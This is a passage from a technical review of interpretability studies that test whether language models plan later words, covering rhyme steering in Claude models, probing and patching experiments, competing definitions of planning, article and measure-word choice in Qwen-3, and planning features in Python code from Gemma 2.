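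The model evidently prepares a place for the injected word, but these examples don't show that it composes the whole line around it. Three of the four "rabbit" lines use a simile with "like a", and three of the four "green" lines use "and" to add the colour to another adjective. Both are common constructions that fit almost any noun or adjective. One line describes a bot as "helpful and green", which uses the injected word but doesn't make much sense.

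One listed success, the poem about rain, ends in "hare" and does not contain the injected word, "rabbit". The researchers may have counted words with nearly the same meaning, or the table may include a line that did not count towards the 70%. The share of lines that ended in exactly the injected word could therefore be lower than 70%. The "hare" ending also suggests that the feature represents the animal more than the word, so the model still has to choose a word for it later.

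The small sample adds further uncertainty. If each poem received each word once, 70% corresponds to 35 of 50 lines, and the true share could plausibly be between about 56% and 81%. The range would be wider if the two results from the same poem tend to agree.

### How far the Haiku evidence reaches

Jacopin points out that the study gives neither a numerical steering strength nor a baseline for the poem tests. The missing baseline only slightly weakens the 25-poem result, since unaltered poems about moonlight or bookshelves would hardly ever end in "rabbit". The missing steering strength matters more. In a different experiment on Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues had to inject features at six times their natural activation, a strength they call unnatural, to make the model give a synonym instead of an antonym. If the poems needed a similar strength, the 70% would show how the model responds to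 an unusually strong plan and would be weaker evidence about the plans it forms by itself.

Suppression and injection also test different things. Suppressing "rabbit" removes something the model had produced, so the changed line shows that the model was relying on it. Injecting "green" shows that the model can use a word placed at the newline, whether or not it normally puts one there. The 25-poem test used injection, so its result does not show that Haiku had planned the original endings of 70% of the poems. The evidence that the model depends on its own plan comes mainly from the carrot couplet.

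Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, so it is uncertain how often Claude 3.5 Haiku forms such plans. They suggest that the CLT may lack features for some planned words, or that the model may not always plan. Researchers cannot use interventions to determine which explanation is right, because they cannot suppress a feature that the CLT does not contain.

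The choice of examples also limits the evidence. The published case studies come from the approximately one quarter of prompts on which the graphs gave satisfying insight. Lindsey and colleagues call them existence proofs, meaning they show that a mechanism operates in certain cases but not how common it is. They also warn that their tools bias the selection, and that even a successful graph captures only a small part of what the model does. Choosing the 25 poems at random partly addresses this concern, but the position sweep used only one poem and one hand-picked "green" feature.

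Haiku appears to represent "rabbit" and "habit" at the same time, each with its own features, but it is unclear how such a mechanism could handle a more complicated plan. Lindsey and colleagues doubt that a fixed set of features could represent every plan a model might need. They suggest that features combine in some way, but they have not yet explained how.

### Tests on later Claude models

As of December 2026, no public study has repeated these interventions with a sparse dictionary on a newer Claude model. Anthropic has tested planned rhymes in later models with other methods, and the results are encouraging but less clear.

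In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied the carrot couplet again, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. One turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction.

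At the newline, the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. It also misquoted the first line of the poem, a reminder that such descriptions can contain invented details. The researchers edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They reconstructed a vector from each version and took the difference, Δ, as the direction in which to steer:

h' = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

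Here h is the residual stream at the newline, ‖h‖ is its length, and α is the length of the added vector as a fraction of ‖h‖. The researchers steered only at the newline and let the model write the line. At α = 0.5 and above, no line ended in "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often, and one line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the success rate at roughly 50%. Some of the lines were incoherent, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer from the one they changed, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be imperfect.

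Besides changing the planned word, the edit replaced carrots with cheese, so the mouse at the end could partly reflect the new topic. Opus 4.6 also produced the same second line as Haiku. Anthropic had published that couplet in March 2025, so the training data of Opus 4.6 may have included it. In that case, the "rabbit" at the newline could come from memory of the published line rather than from working out a rhyme. Using a new couplet would have avoided this second problem.

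The same study provides a check on the original result. Instead of adding a direction, the researchers replaced the entire residual stream at the newline with the vector reconstructed from the edited description, scaled to the original length. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. The newline therefore controls the rhyme in Haiku even when tested without a sparse dictionary, which makes it less likely that the CLT had created the effect. However, the check comes from the same company and uses the same couplet.

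*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic released in July 2026, does use a fresh couplet, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its default model. Its method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for each token in the vocabulary. The researchers measure how a small change to the residual stream at a given layer affects the final layer, at the same position and all later ones. They average this over a thousand prompts to obtain a matrix J. If u is a token's unembedding vector, the token's direction is

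v = Jᵀu

Adding a token's direction v to the stream makes the model more likely, on average, to write that token now or later. To exchange two words, the researchers measure how much of each word's direction the stream contains and swap the two amounts. For example, a stream with 3 units of "fight" and 0.5 of "light" would end up with 0.5 of "fight" and 3 of "light". Everything outside these two directions stays the same.

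The test began with the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the ending became "morning light". Both endings rhyme with "night", but the word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning". This resembles the effect of "rabbit" on "like" in Haiku, and is ambiguous in the same way, because "morning" and "light" often occur together.

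The researchers made the exchange at every token position, so the result cannot show where Sonnet 4.5 stores the rhyme. It is also a single example. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the whole line as changing, but only the last two words differ in the example from the full study.

The summary also reports a much broader intervention, in which the researchers removed the most active of these word directions at every point in a text. The model still wrote fluently, but its rhyming poetry became worse than that of a much smaller, unaltered model. Its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero and its summarisation also got worse, so the decline in rhyming could be due to a general loss of complex processing as much as to the removal of a planned word.

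## What must be shown before an effect counts as evidence of a stored plan?

Before Lindsey and colleagues changed features inside Haiku, most research on planning in language models tried only to predict later text from a model's activations. This research showed that activations carry a good deal of information about words the model has yet to write, but not that the model uses that information. Researchers have since proposed stricter definitions of planning that require an intervention, so the same result can count as planning under one definition but not another.

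### Reading later words from one activation

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied how much a single activation vector reveals about upcoming tokens in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. In one of their methods, the model is given "Madison Square Garden is located in", which it would continue with "New York City". The researchers copy the vector at "in" from one layer and paste it into the last position of an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about". If the model then outputs "New York City", the vector must have carried that information.

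Ordinary prompts revealed little about later tokens, so the researchers trained an artificial prompt of ten vectors to reveal more. This method worked best in the middle layers, where its predictions matched GPT-J's own later tokens in more than 48% of cases. A baseline that used only the frequencies of adjacent tokens matched them in 20%.

The task was easier than it sounds because the researchers tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and they supplied the correct tokens in between. For example, the method already had "New" as input when it had to produce "York". Accuracy was also much higher on predictable text, at 95% where GPT-J's confidence in its next token was very high and 26% where it was low.

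### Why later words leave traces

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two reasons an early activation can contain information about later tokens, pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something that is no use at the current position but will help at a later one. With breadcrumbs, what the model computes to predict the next token also happens to help with later ones.

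Training can encourage both. Let ℓ_j be the loss (the prediction error) at position j, and θ_i the model's weights as used at position i. The gradient that updates the weights is

∇ℓ = Σ_i Σ_{j≥i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j

The terms with j = i improve the prediction at position i. The terms with j > i change the computation at position i to improve later predictions, and only these can train a model to pre-cache. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without the j > i terms. The myopia gap, the difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, measures how much the ordinary model gains from pre-caching.

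Transformers can learn to pre-cache. In an artificial task, each position received a number whose sine the model would need only later. In one version, the ordinary model's loss was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 it would have got by always answering zero. On ordinary text, the smallest GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could use no earlier position at all had a loss of 5.33. Using earlier text therefore reduced the loss by 2.05, and pre-caching accounted for 0.12 of that, or about 6%. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with size in the Pythia models, but the largest one tested had 2.8 billion parameters.

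*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports a similar result for Gemma 2. The features that most helped a linear map predict tokens up to five positions ahead tended to be less pre-cached. The paper presents this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs and against implicit planning.

But breadcrumbs and planning are compatible under at least some definitions. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", a model that represents "accountant" before it writes the article can immediately use that representation to choose "an". The representation is useful at the current position, so it isn't pre-caching, and a myopic model could learn it too. Hanna and Ameisen would still call this planning, because the later word determines the earlier one. A small myopia gap is therefore weak evidence about whether Haiku does the kind of planning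 that Lindsey and colleagues looked for.

### Planning defined as decodability

Some later studies made decodability itself the definition of planning. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained probes, which are small networks that predict some property from a model's activations. Their probes read the prompt's activations and predicted six properties of the response before the model had written any of it:

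- its length
- the number of reasoning steps in a solution to a maths problem
- the animal that would appear in a story
- the option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a claim would match the facts

Dong and colleagues conclude that a model plans its response if a probe does clearly better than a trivial baseline. Their probes met this standard for all six properties, in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. When they applied the animal probe at later points in the story, its accuracy fell in the middle and rose again as the animal's name approached.

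Some of these properties are unlikely to be planned. A model presumably doesn't plan to get a medical exam question wrong, and a probe that predicts the mistake may only be detecting how hard the question is. The length of a response depends on what the prompt asks for, so a probe that predicts length may only be detecting that request.

*ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) states a "planning decodability hypothesis", under which a model plans at a given scale, such as a paragraph, if its activations reveal content at that scale before the model writes it. The paper extends a 2024 study by Pochinkov and others, which found information about the next paragraph's topic at the newline between paragraphs.

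In one experiment, researchers copied Llama 3.2 3B's activations at the paragraph break into an otherwise blank prompt, let the model write, and scored how similar the result was to the real next paragraph. The average was 0.43, compared with 0.20 for a blank prompt and 0.82 when the model rewrote the paragraph with its full context. A separate decoder trained on the same activations scored 0.55. Showing the model the first five tokens of the real paragraph gave 0.50, so the paragraph break held about as much information about the next paragraph as its first five tokens did.

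In Gemma 2 9B, most of the information about the next paragraph appeared only at the paragraph break. Similarity to the next paragraph averaged 0.12 just before the break and 0.48 at it. A further experiment tested which layers matter, but its prompt had already named the second paragraph's topic. Finding that topic at the break might therefore show only that the model had retrieved it from the prompt.

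Pochinkov and colleagues point out two weaknesses of their definition. A powerful decoder may infer a plan from correlations when the model has none, and a decoder that detects no plan may have missed one that exists.

Instead of using a decoder, *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) estimates how much information a model's computation on the prompt shares with each later token. In models trained on artificial grammars, the shared information mostly concerned the next few tokens, while in models trained to find paths it extended further ahead. Like a decoder, this estimate can show that information is present but not whether the model uses it.

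### The counting objection

Hanna and Ameisen object that text can be predictable without being planned. Suppose a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict several numbers ahead from any point in the sequence, but the model needs only the current number to produce the next. Probes can also decode information that a model never uses.

To test the objection, they repeated the animal experiment. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced an animal. They kept the cases with the four most common animals, typically 600 or more, and trained a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt. On Llama-3-8B, one of the models Dong and colleagues had used, the probe's F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer except the first. Random guesses among four animals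 would score about 0.25, so they had reproduced the original finding.

They then replaced all the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the decoded information determined the animal, the story should have switched to the new one. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested, and in most cases the animal didn't change at all. The successes may be partly luck, since a random switch to one of the other three animals would produce the right one a third of the time.

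This is good evidence that the probe was mostly detecting something other than a plan, but it doesn't rule out a plan elsewhere. The rest of the prompt kept its original activations, so the model could have retrieved the animal from there or computed it again. Hanna and Ameisen's second argument doesn't depend on the patch. One story continued with a "small, curious fox" that darted into a garage. Almost any animal could have replaced the fox, so nothing in the sentence seems to prepare for a fox in particular.

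### Definitions that require an intervention

Hanna and Ameisen therefore define planning by what a representation causes. Given a prompt of *n* tokens, a model plans a later word or concept *t* if it has a representation of *t* that

- causes it to write *t* at position *n* + *k*, with *k* > 1 (forward planning), and
- causes it to write a context that licenses *t* (backward planning).

Because *k* is greater than 1, at least one token must come between the prompt and *t*. Licensing a word means creating a context in which it fits, as "an" does for "accountant". The definition doesn't set a threshold for licensing, which Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge is hard to measure.

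*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* gives criteria that a program can mostly check by itself. Let y_n be the token the model is about to write and y_m a later one. A sparse autoencoder feature at some position before y_n is evidence of planning if it has two properties:

- Future-token encoding: y_m is among the K tokens that the feature's decoder vector promotes most. The reported cases use the top ten.
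- Precursor influence: if researchers subtract a multiple of the decoder vector at the feature's position and let the model continue, y_n changes, at least one token between y_n and y_m changes, and y_m disappears from the output.

In the carrot couplet, y_n need not be the first word of the line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" at the newline, Haiku still began the line with "His hunger was" but continued with "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". The test therefore fails if y_n is "His" but succeeds if it is "like". The "rabbit" features would still have to pass the future-token test, which depends on how directly they promote that word.

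The study labels a feature "planning" if it passes both tests, "improvisation" if it promotes y_m but has an effect only just before that word, and "neither" if it promotes no later token. It adds a "can't say" class for cases where y_m is already in the prompt or where the intervention turns the output into nonsense.

Precursor influence requires the words in between to change, but they don't have to lead anywhere. *What's the plan?* closes this gap by calling planning successful only if those words make the goal more likely. If w stands for the words the model writes with the representation in place, and w′ for those it writes without it, the requirement amounts to

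P(goal | w) > P(goal | w′)

If suppressing "rabbit" had changed "His hunger was" to "Her hunger was", w and w′ would differ, but neither would lead to the word "rabbit". "Like a starving" clearly leads to "rabbit" better than "a powerful" does.

The study measures this by having the model fill in the last word of its own line without seeing the rest of the poem. For example, the model has to complete "And stood for years, enduring every". If it had shaped the line to reach the rhyme, it should produce "trick", or another word with that ending, more often than it does for lines written to other rhymes. Hanna and Ameisen's test for backward planning keeps the first line and continues to steer the model towards the rhyme, so it measures the combined effect of the line and the steering.

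The two studies also define "forward planning" differently. Hanna and Ameisen require the early representation to cause the later word. *What's the plan?* requires it only to encode properties of that word, and adds the causal requirement for successful planning. The second definition allows for plans that fail, which seems right because a model could plan to use a word but write a line in which that word would be awkward.

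In *Where's the Plan?*, a position holds a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can decode the rhyming word there substantially better than at other positions. The paper's stronger notion is a causally active planning site, a position that passes the patching test described earlier, whether or not a probe can decode the rhyme there. Only the patching test shows that the model uses the information. Attention might copy the sound of the first line's last word to the newline without any later step using it. Being able to decode an upcoming word is at least not a general property of text, because in ordinary prose the same kind of probe predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did.

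Finally, Jacopin separates three claims in the Haiku result: the intervention works at only one position, that position is the newline, and features for the planned word are already active there. These claims concern where a plan is held and don't establish whether it shapes the line.

| Definition | Is the later word readable early? | Must it cause the later word? | Must it change the words in between? | Must those words lead to it? |
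|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues; Pochinkov and colleagues | Yes, or some property of the later text | No | No | No |
| *Where's the Plan?*, planning-compatible | Yes, better than at other positions | No | No | No |
| *Where's the Plan?*, causally active site | Not required | Yes | No | No |
| Jacopin, all three claims | Yes, features active at the newline | Yes, from the newline only | No | No |
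| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* | Yes, in the decoder's top K | Yes | Yes, including the next token | No |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Yes, as a representation of the word or concept | Yes | Yes | Yes, they must license it |
| *What's the plan?*, successful planning | Yes, or properties such as its rhyme | Yes | Yes | Yes, they must make it more likely |

### "The capital of Texas is Austin"

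Hanna and Ameisen use the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" to show why they need a backward condition. A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later, which would satisfy the forward condition. But "is" would follow "The capital of Texas" whatever the capital was, so the model has retrieved a fact early without using it to choose the word in between.

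This case also fails the test for precursor influence, since the next token, "is", stays the same. It would meet the purely causal criteria if someone extended them from rhymes to facts. Replacing the activations at "Texas" with those for "California" should produce "Sacramento", which would make "Texas" a causally active site. Jacopin's three claims could also hold, with "Texas" in place of the newline.

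A likelihood test alone would also be misleading. "Austin" is far more likely after "The capital of Texas is" than after "The capital of Texas", but the representation of Austin did not help produce "is". The definition in *What's the plan?* avoids this mistake only because it also requires the representation to have produced the words leading up to the planned one.

When the first line of a couplet ends in "fright", replacing the early-layer activations at that word with those for "pain" is much like editing the prompt, and any model that can rhyme would change the ending of the second line. An effect there is therefore weak evidence of a plan. An effect at the newline is stronger evidence, because a newline has no sound to rhyme with, so any information about the rhyme must have come from earlier tokens.

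### A goal word that is already in the prompt

One of the "can't say" cases in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* is a Python function that checks whether numbers are divisible by k. Just before the model writes "==", some features promote "for", which comes a few tokens later in "for element in tup". But "for" also appears a line earlier, in "for tup in tuples_list", so the features may only reflect a word the model has just read. Suppressing them changed the code and removed the later "for". This result meets both criteria but doesn't show whether the features reflect a plan or the earlier word.

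Excluding cases where the answer already appears in the prompt is cautious, but it can discard real plans. Hanna and Ameisen use prompts like "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there", which the model should continue with "is 1". The rule would exclude this prompt because it contains "1", even though the model has to work out the number before it can choose between "is" and "are". If there are 5 cats and 4 leave, the answer is still 1, but the prompt no longer contains it.

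The other reason for the label "can't say" is that the intervention may have damaged the model. In a function for tetrahedral numbers, suppressing features for an opening bracket made the model write "the" over and over. Such an intervention can change the next token, change the tokens in between and remove the goal, so it can meet the causal criterion by breaking the model. A test that requires a particular new word, such as "green" at the end of a sensible line, is harder to pass this way.

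### A phrase that works as one long word

A model may treat "an accountant" as a single word. Writing "an" would then need no more planning than writing "New" before "York". The two conditions set by Hanna and Ameisen don't rule this out. A representation of New York meets both, because it causes the model to write "York" and also to write "New" first, which makes "York" a fitting next word. Taken literally, the conditions would count writing out almost any long name as planning.

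They reply that models show the same pattern with "there is 1 dog", where the model is much less likely to have stored "is 1 dog" as one unit. That is a fair answer for "is" and "are", but it doesn't directly show what happens with "an accountant".

The researchers also considered whether the "accountant" feature might simply point towards "an" in the model's activations. When they froze all the other features, changing the "accountant" feature had a much weaker effect on the choice of article, so part of its influence must pass through other features, such as those for "say an". A simple overlap between vectors is therefore an unlikely explanation. The result is weaker evidence against the single-word objection, because a memorised phrase could also work through intermediate features.

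Pal and colleagues similarly worried that the later tokens they could decode might mostly be the ends of names. They tested names separately and found accuracies of 44%, 42% and 37% for one, two and three tokens beyond the next. These were about the same as for other text or slightly lower, so their method wasn't limited to reading stored names.

The criteria in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* require a change in some token between y_n and y_m. If y_n is "an" and y_m is "accountant", there is no token between them. Read strictly, the criteria can therefore never count the choice of "an" as planning, although the study describes them as working at any distance.

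### Association instead of planning

A helpful association can meet even the stricter definitions of a plan. "Rabbit" features might promote "like" only because animals are common in similes. Since "like" does make "rabbit" more likely, this association would satisfy the likelihood requirement as well as a plan would. The choice of "an" before "accountant" is better evidence here, because "an" has nothing to do with bookkeeping and is linked to "accountant" only by grammar. But that plan reaches just one word ahead.

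Two other things could produce a positive result on the fill-in test in *What's the plan?* without any planning. A first line that ends in "night" may lead to a second line about darkness, which could make "light" easy to guess. A model could also keep writing until a rhyme happened to fit, and end the line there. Removing the last word would then leave a gap where a rhyme fits.

The study compares its results with the rates for other rhymes. This accounts for words that are common everywhere, but it rules out neither alternative explanation. Steering partly addresses the topic problem, because the first line stays the same while the target rhyme changes. However, the steering direction is an average over lines with the target rhyme, so it may include some of their subject matter as well as their sound.

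### Plans that the criteria would miss

The backward condition can miss a plan if the words before the planned word would have been the same without it. Suppose the model commits to "rabbit" at the newline but would have written "His hunger was like a starving" anyway. Suppressing "rabbit" would change only the last word, and Hanna and Ameisen would record forward planning without backward planning. Whether a model meets their full definition therefore depends partly on whether the task calls for words that constrain the text before them, such as words that need "an".

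Future-token encoding, like the decoder scan described earlier, can miss a plan because it counts only features that directly promote the later word. Hanna and Ameisen use a more lenient rule to find planning features, since they also consider the texts that activate a feature.

Criteria based on position assume that a plan is stored mainly at one position. If a model held the rhyme at both the last word and the newline, replacing one copy would leave the other intact, so both positions might look causally inactive. A plan repeated equally at every word of the line would not count as planning-compatible under *Where's the Plan?*, because no position would stand out.

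A plan can also be less specific than a word. If a model has planned the "-ight" sound but not yet "light" or "night", a search for one particular later token may miss the plan. The tests in *What's the plan?* and *Where's the Plan?* can detect it because they count any word with the right rhyme.

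## Do the tests find plans in ordinary sentences, code and written reasoning?

To write a rhyme, a model may have to plan six or seven words ahead. Hanna and Ameisen also tried a much easier test, in which the model has to plan only one word past the next. They gave the Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and checked whether the next token was "an". The only reason to choose "an" over "a" is the noun "accountant", which the model has not yet written.

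### Which models choose the right article

The test set has 458 descriptions, 108 of professions and 350 of other nouns. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote them, and the researchers removed or rewrote the vague ones. Each prompt starts with a completed example, such as a sentence ending in "is a therapist", because without one the models tended to continue with something other than an article.

Only 105 of the descriptions need "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so Hanna and Ameisen report recall for each article separately. Recall of "an" is the share of those 105 descriptions on which the model chose "an". Every model's recall of "a" was above 0.8. The two smallest models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) always chose "a", so their recall of "an" was zero. Recall of "an" rose at 4 billion parameters and again at 8 billion, and passed 0.8 at 14 billion.

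When the researchers supplied the correct article, even the smaller models wrote the intended noun fairly often, and the larger ones did so more than 80% of the time. The smaller models could therefore often produce the noun, but had difficulty using it in advance to select the correct article.

The researchers also supplied the wrong article, as in "Someone who handles financial records is a". The best models still wrote the intended noun in 30% to 40% of cases. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the plan was sometimes strong enough to override the article. But the description is still in the prompt, so a model could choose "accountant" from it without having planned the word earlier.

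### Removing and boosting the planned noun

In the attribution graph for the accountant sentence, features for "accountant" are active on "is". They activate features that promote the start of that word, which then activate features that promote "an". The "accountant" features are also active on ordinary texts about accountants, so they are not specific to planning. The researchers used the automatic rule described earlier to find such features across the whole dataset, and it picked out much the same features as they had found by hand.

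In sentences that needed "an", setting these features to zero made a model less likely to write "an" where it had originally chosen the right article. Multiplying them by 5 sharply raised the probability of "an" where it had originally chosen the wrong one. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a".

This asymmetry arises partly because the same change in logits can change probabilities by different amounts. Suppose a model's general preference for "a" puts its logit 2 above that of "an", a planned noun adds 3 to the logit of its own article, and only the two articles are possible. Before "accountant", "an" is ahead by 1 with the plan and behind by 2 without it, so removing the plan lowers its probability by .61, from .73 to .12. Before "therapist", "a" is ahead by 5 with the plan and by 2 without it, so its probability falls by only .11, from .99 to .88.

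Some evidence also suggests that the models rely on the plan less when they write "a". Hanna and Ameisen measured how much of the influence in each attribution graph passed through the planning features. For sentences that needed "an", this share was larger when the model got the article right than when it got it wrong. For sentences that needed "a", the share was larger when the model got the article wrong, but the difference was smaller, although the number of planning features was about the same. The share was never large, probably because many features indicate only that some article should come next.

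A model that writes "a" by default may represent "therapist" early without using it to choose between "a" and "an". That would be forward planning at most, like representing "Austin" before writing "is" in the sentence about Texas.

As a control, the researchers changed the same number of randomly chosen features active at the same position as there were planning features in that sentence. Setting these to zero occasionally did harm, but multiplying them by 5 never brought the improvement seen with planning features. A stricter control would inject "therapist" in place of "accountant" and check whether the model switches from "an" to "a".

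The planning features also help explain why the middle-sized models are inconsistent. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had many active planning features on the "an" sentences they got right and noticeably fewer on those they got wrong. The 14-billion-parameter model had many in both cases, and the two smallest models had few in either. Multiplying an inactive feature by 5 leaves it at zero, so the boost can only have worked where a model already represented the noun, but too weakly.

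### What freezing the other features rules out

The direct-effects test checks whether the "accountant" feature favours "an" only because their vectors happen to overlap. Such an overlap, combined with features that promote both "a" and "an", would be enough to make the model choose "an" correctly.

With the other features frozen, the change in the gap between the two logits, apart from a final rescaling, is

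(a'_f − a_f) d_f · (u_an − u_a)

where a_f and a'_f are the feature's old and new activations, d_f is its decoder vector, and u_an and u_a are the unembedding vectors of the two articles. If overlap explained the result, the intervention should work about as well as before.

Instead, setting the planning features to zero did less harm, and boosting them lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. Most of the effect must therefore pass through other features. Hanna and Ameisen also boosted the same planning features in fragments of children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it, which also suggests that the noun features don't promote articles by themselves.

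Those other features could still represent either a rule about sounds or a memorised phrase. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) supports the rule, since it reports that the component of a word's representation along a direction for its sound affects the choice between "a" and "an". Memorising a phrase would not require a separate representation of sound.

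### Verbs, Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

Hanna and Ameisen respond to the objection that "an accountant" may work as one long word by pointing to the choice between "is" and "are" in sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". They tested 360 such sentences, along with 411 Spanish descriptions that lead to "el" or "la".

| Choice | Rarer form | Recall of the rarer form | Effect of changing planning features |
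|---|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | "an" | 0 in the two smallest models, above 0.8 at 14 billion parameters | Clear for "an", almost none for "a" |
| "is" or "are" | "is" | Very low in the two smallest, just below chance at 4 billion, perfect from 8 billion | Clear for "is", almost none for "are" |
| "el" or "la" | "la" | Rises with size but never exceeds 0.6 | Little for either |

The verb task shows most clearly that a model can work out an answer without using it to choose earlier words. Small models wrote "there are 1 dog", so they did the subtraction but did not use the result to choose the verb. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, the small models still gave the correct number almost every time. The 14-billion-parameter model often changed the number to suit the verb, such as writing "1" after an incorrect "is".

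The features for "1" are unlikely to be copies of a number in the prompt. The dataset's size fits a design with ten animals for each of the 36 ways to subtract a smaller number from a larger one, using numbers from 1 to 9. If that is the design, 80 sentences have the answer 1, and only the ten that subtract 1 from 2 contain a "1" before the answer.

The verb task has its own weakness as a reply to the objection about stored phrases. With the other features frozen, the interventions had more effect on the verbs than on the articles, though still less than in the full test, so some direct overlap between "1" and "is" may contribute. Features for numbers above 3 were also rare, and the researchers could not tell whether the models lacked them or the transcoders had missed them.

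The Spanish interventions did little, mainly because the models had few planning features on these sentences, and those they had were for the English words. A feature for the English "octopus" carries no grammatical gender, so the model would need another step to link it to the masculine "pulpo" and then to "el". Hanna and Ameisen think Qwen-3 may not be good enough at Spanish.

The researchers ran a more demanding test in Chinese, which Qwen-3 handles well. Chinese usually requires a measure word between a number and a noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle". The researchers wrote ten sentences that call for different measure words. They suppressed the features for the coming noun in one sentence and injected those for the noun in another, then checked whether the model wrote the measure word that goes with the injected noun. The smallest model did so in about 20% of cases, and the larger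 ones in up to 52%.

This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because general damage to the model would rarely produce one particular new word. But ten sentences is a small sample, and part of the effect may come from the words' meanings. Freezing the other features still left about half the effect. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that some measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns that the noun features promote them directly.

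### Searching programs for plans

Code can involve longer plans than the choice of a single article or verb, since an early line may only make sense given what comes later. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* covers 60 short Python tasks from MBPP, a collection of 974 basic programming problems with tests. The researchers used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which was trained further to follow instructions, and chose only tasks that it solved.

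Testing every feature at every position would be too slow. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and the sparse autoencoders have 16,384 features in each, so a prompt of 100 tokens gives over 40 million combinations. (The paper gives 4.2 million, which is ten times too low.) The researchers therefore narrowed the search in five steps:

1. They found the smallest set of features that could recover at least 60% of the model's original prediction of the next token with the others switched off. This left 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature and position.
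2. They kept those that strongly promoted a token from later in the finished program, and grouped them by layer, position and later token. A group had about 50 members on average.
3. They suppressed each group at several strengths and let the model continue. A group counted as a possible plan if it met the criteria for precursor influence described earlier and the new text was not nonsense.
4. For each group that passed, they worked back through earlier positions to find the first feature whose suppression still removed the later token.
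5. They tested the remaining features immediately before the later token. Features that had an effect only there counted as improvisation.

The pipeline can find a plan only after the model has carried it out, because it can't identify which later tokens to look for without the finished program.

In one task, the model had to sort pairs such as ('Maths', 97) by their second value. It had written "return sorted(marks" and was about to continue with ", key=lambda x: x[1]". Python counts from 0, so the 1 selects the second value. A feature in the model's first layer (layer 0) was active on "sorted" and promoted "1" more than any other token. When the researchers suppressed the features for "1", the model closed the bracket without adding the key. The program then sorted by subject name and failed its tests.

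Another task asked for the nth tetrahedral number, which is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The model was about to write the opening bracket of this formula. The pipeline traced a plan for the "2" in "n + 2" back to a layer 0 feature on the word "find", near the beginning of the prompt. With that feature suppressed, the model wrote "tetrahedral_number(n-1) + 1", which is wrong and contains no "2".

### Is a feature in the first layer a plan?

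The feature on "find" cannot be a plan for the formula, because a transformer's activations cannot depend on later tokens. The prompt first mentions tetrahedral numbers after "find", in the instruction to write "a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". Another task in the same study, which is to find tuples divisible by k, has an identical prompt through "find", so the activations at that word are the same in both tasks.

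The suppression changed the program, but only because later positions use the altered activations at "find". A real plan for "2" may exist later, for example at "return", where the model has read the whole task. Step 4 works back to the earliest position where an intervention has an effect, so it can move past a plan to an earlier position where the intervention only disturbs that plan.

The main text and the appendix also conflict on which token was suppressed in this case, with "2" in the main text and "1" in the appendix. If the appendix is right, the case should not count, because "1" was already in the prompt and still appears in the altered program.

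The sorting case is more plausible, since the model had read "second value" before it reached "sorted". But by layer 0 the model has done only one round of attention, so it has had little opportunity to work out that the second value means index 1. The feature for "1" may be active just because "sorted" is often followed in Python programs by a key with an index. The researchers could check by asking the model to sort by the third value. If the feature for "1" were still just as active on "sorted", it would not be a plan for this particular program.

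Labels are also less reliable this early in the network. Gemma 2 uses the same set of vectors to represent incoming tokens and to score outgoing ones, so a layer 0 feature that points towards "1" may only make later layers process its position as if it held a "1". Chance matches are also likely, because 25,000 entries with ten promoted tokens each give 250,000 chances to match a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. The researchers found features that passed both criteria even though only one of their ten tokens was related to the program.

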